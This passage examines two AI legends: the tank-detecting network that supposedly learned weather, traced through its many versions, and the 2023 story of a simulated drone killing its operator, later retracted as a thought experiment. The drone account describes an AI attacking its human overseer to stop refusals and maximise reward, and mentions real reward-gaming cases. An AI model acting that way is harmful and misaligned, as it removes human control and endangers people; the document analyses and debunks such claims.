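Fraser (1998) published one of the fullest versions on the web. In it, researchers take 100 photos of tanks behind trees and 100 of trees alone, lock half of each group in a vault, and train the network on the rest. The network then classifies all 100 vault photos correctly. The chance of doing this by guessing is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, so the network must have learned some difference between the two groups rather than just memorising the training photos. But the vault photos came from the same two days as the training photos, so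 researchers would have needed photos from other days to tell whether the network was detecting tanks or weather.

This is sound advice about testing, which is why teachers like the story. The details change from one telling to the next. Branwen's collection includes versions by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (with his brother Stuart), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio and a lecturer at Rice University. The next table compares them with Fraser's.

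| Version | Difference between the photos | How the mistake came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Sunny with tanks, cloudy without | The researchers took more photos in the same woods |
| Fraser, 1998 | Cloudy with tanks, sunny without | The Pentagon ordered new photos |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Clear photos of friendly tanks, blurry spy photos of enemy ones | Robot tanks fired at nothing or at everything |
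| Minsky, 2011 | Two rolls of film, developed differently | The researchers found out a few hours later |
| Poggio, 2017 | American tanks in sunshine, Russian ones under cloud | Analysts realised later |

Stories about real events also change in retelling, as the one about Sims's falling creatures did. But readers can check that story against papers from 1994. For the tank story, every chain of citations Branwen followed ended with someone who had heard it elsewhere. A 1994 chemistry review, for instance, cites an episode of the BBC television series *Horizon*.

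The earliest full version in print that Branwen found is the 1992 article by the Dreyfus brothers. Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, appears to have told the story earlier, in a BBC documentary series broadcast in November 1991. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman describes a military dataset that seemed a promising candidate for the story's source, but he rules it out because the 1992 article already had the story. Kaufman also noticed that the brothers call the story "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" in the article (connectionism is the study of neural networks). In a book published the same year, Hubert Dreyfus leaves out the words "the legend of" and presents the army's failure as fact.

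Some evidence suggests that the tank story is older. One person told Branwen that they had heard it in 1984, with pigeons in place of the neural network. In a 2013 email to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin said that the story came from him. He recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier on a network trained to detect tanks in pictures. Afterwards, he stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim.

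Fredkin didn't say anyone had checked. Branwen suggests that the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who built a system in 1962 and 1963 to recognise tanks in aerial photos. In this reconstruction, someone in the audience repeated Fredkin's question, and over the years it turned into a statement. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the system had worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. Classifying them would have stopped the researchers from publishing results that could have shown whether the rumour was true.

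Their system was also unlikely to make this mistake, because it processed the photos with a Laplacian, a calculation that compares each point with the points around it. If a point has brightness 60 and its neighbours average 50, the difference is 10. On a day when everything is 30 units brighter, the values are 90 and 80, and the difference is still 10. A related report from 1962 noted that the operation removes the absolute level of brightness, so the researchers had considered the problem that they overlook in the legend.

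Branwen's origin story is plausible but has weak points. Fredkin was remembering a remark from half a century before, and he named neither the speaker nor the system. He remembered a "random net", whereas Kanal and Randall set the weights of theirs by statistical methods, so he may have been at a different talk. The case against the tank story rests on the missing experiment and on how freely the details vary, so it doesn't depend on whether Branwen is right about the origin.

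People have kept telling the story despite doubts that it happened. In 1994 a contributor to an internet forum on computer risks told it and asked whether it was true or "urban folklore". Fraser wrote that it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter". A 2003 computer architecture textbook presented it as a real US military project. Mateos (2017) cited Branwen's investigation in a mailing-list discussion and accepted that the event never happened, but still called the legend relevant.

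Real cases weaken this defence. One is Shane's network, which looked for fingers instead of a fish. Another, from the paper behind the Illinois lecture's pinball clip, is an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photos. But real cases can also be retold inaccurately. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to test whether people could spot the problem. A 2017 article described it as a network that had learned the wrong thing by accident.

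Branwen also thinks the legend exaggerates how often modern image networks fail this way. Researchers now routinely vary the brightness and colour of training images and check which parts of an image affect the answer, so someone would probably notice early if a network relied only on overall brightness.

### The drone that killed its operator

The drone story spread in about a week, much faster than the tank story, which took decades. On 23 and 24 May 2023, the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference in London on air combat, with just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, was one of the speakers. The society published a long report on the event, Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*.

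According to a passage of that report reprinted by Gizmodo, Hamilton described a "simulated test" in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each attack. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it treated the operator's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator in the simulation.

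The passage was circulating online by 1 June. The society then added a correction, which Daily Kos's *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces. In it, Hamilton described the episode as a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he told the society, and nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. He also said that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

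A careful reader could have doubted the story earlier, because it makes sense only if the drone may attack unless someone stops it. Suppose there are ten missile sites and the operator would forbid attacks on four, so the drone destroys six while the operator is alive. Killing the operator raises the total to ten under that rule, but lowers it to zero if the drone needs permission for each attack. An operator who has the final say sounds more like the second rule, under which the drone would destroy more sites by protecting the operator.

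Somebody would also have had to put an operator in the simulated world, allow weapons to hit them, and make their death end the refusals. A reinforcement learning program would then have had to try the attack during training and score better afterwards. All of this is possible, and OpenAI's hide-and-seek players found stranger strategies. But Sims, Murphy and the Freiburg team could all describe the score and the software behind their stories, and the drone story came without a description of either.

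The story also seemed credible because Hamilton had the right rank and job, a respected society had published his account, and the machine's supposed motive matched real cases such as the boat race. In its heading, the society asked whether Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, was already here. *Be Nice to Your Drone*, a post on the aviation blog Fear of Landing, gives a fair account of the confusion. Hamilton was describing a hypothetical problem, but it came across as a simulation that had really taken place.

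*Skynet goes rogue*, an article in the trade publication Defence Connect, said that the drone had decided it would be more efficient to remove its operator, and that Hamilton's talk had given details of "the test". A copy saved in June 2026, three years after the correction, still has that wording. DP Tribune, a local news site, also reported the story as fact. Its article links to another about a US military jet that an AI had flown for 17 hours, which makes the drone story seem like the next in a series of similar events.

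The corrections were also uneven. Gizmodo printed the original passage alongside the news that Hamilton and the society were backing away from it, and admitted that the car site Jalopnik had picked up the story, but it got the society's name wrong. Daily Kos included Hamilton's denial in full, under a headline in which the drone still kills its commanding officer.
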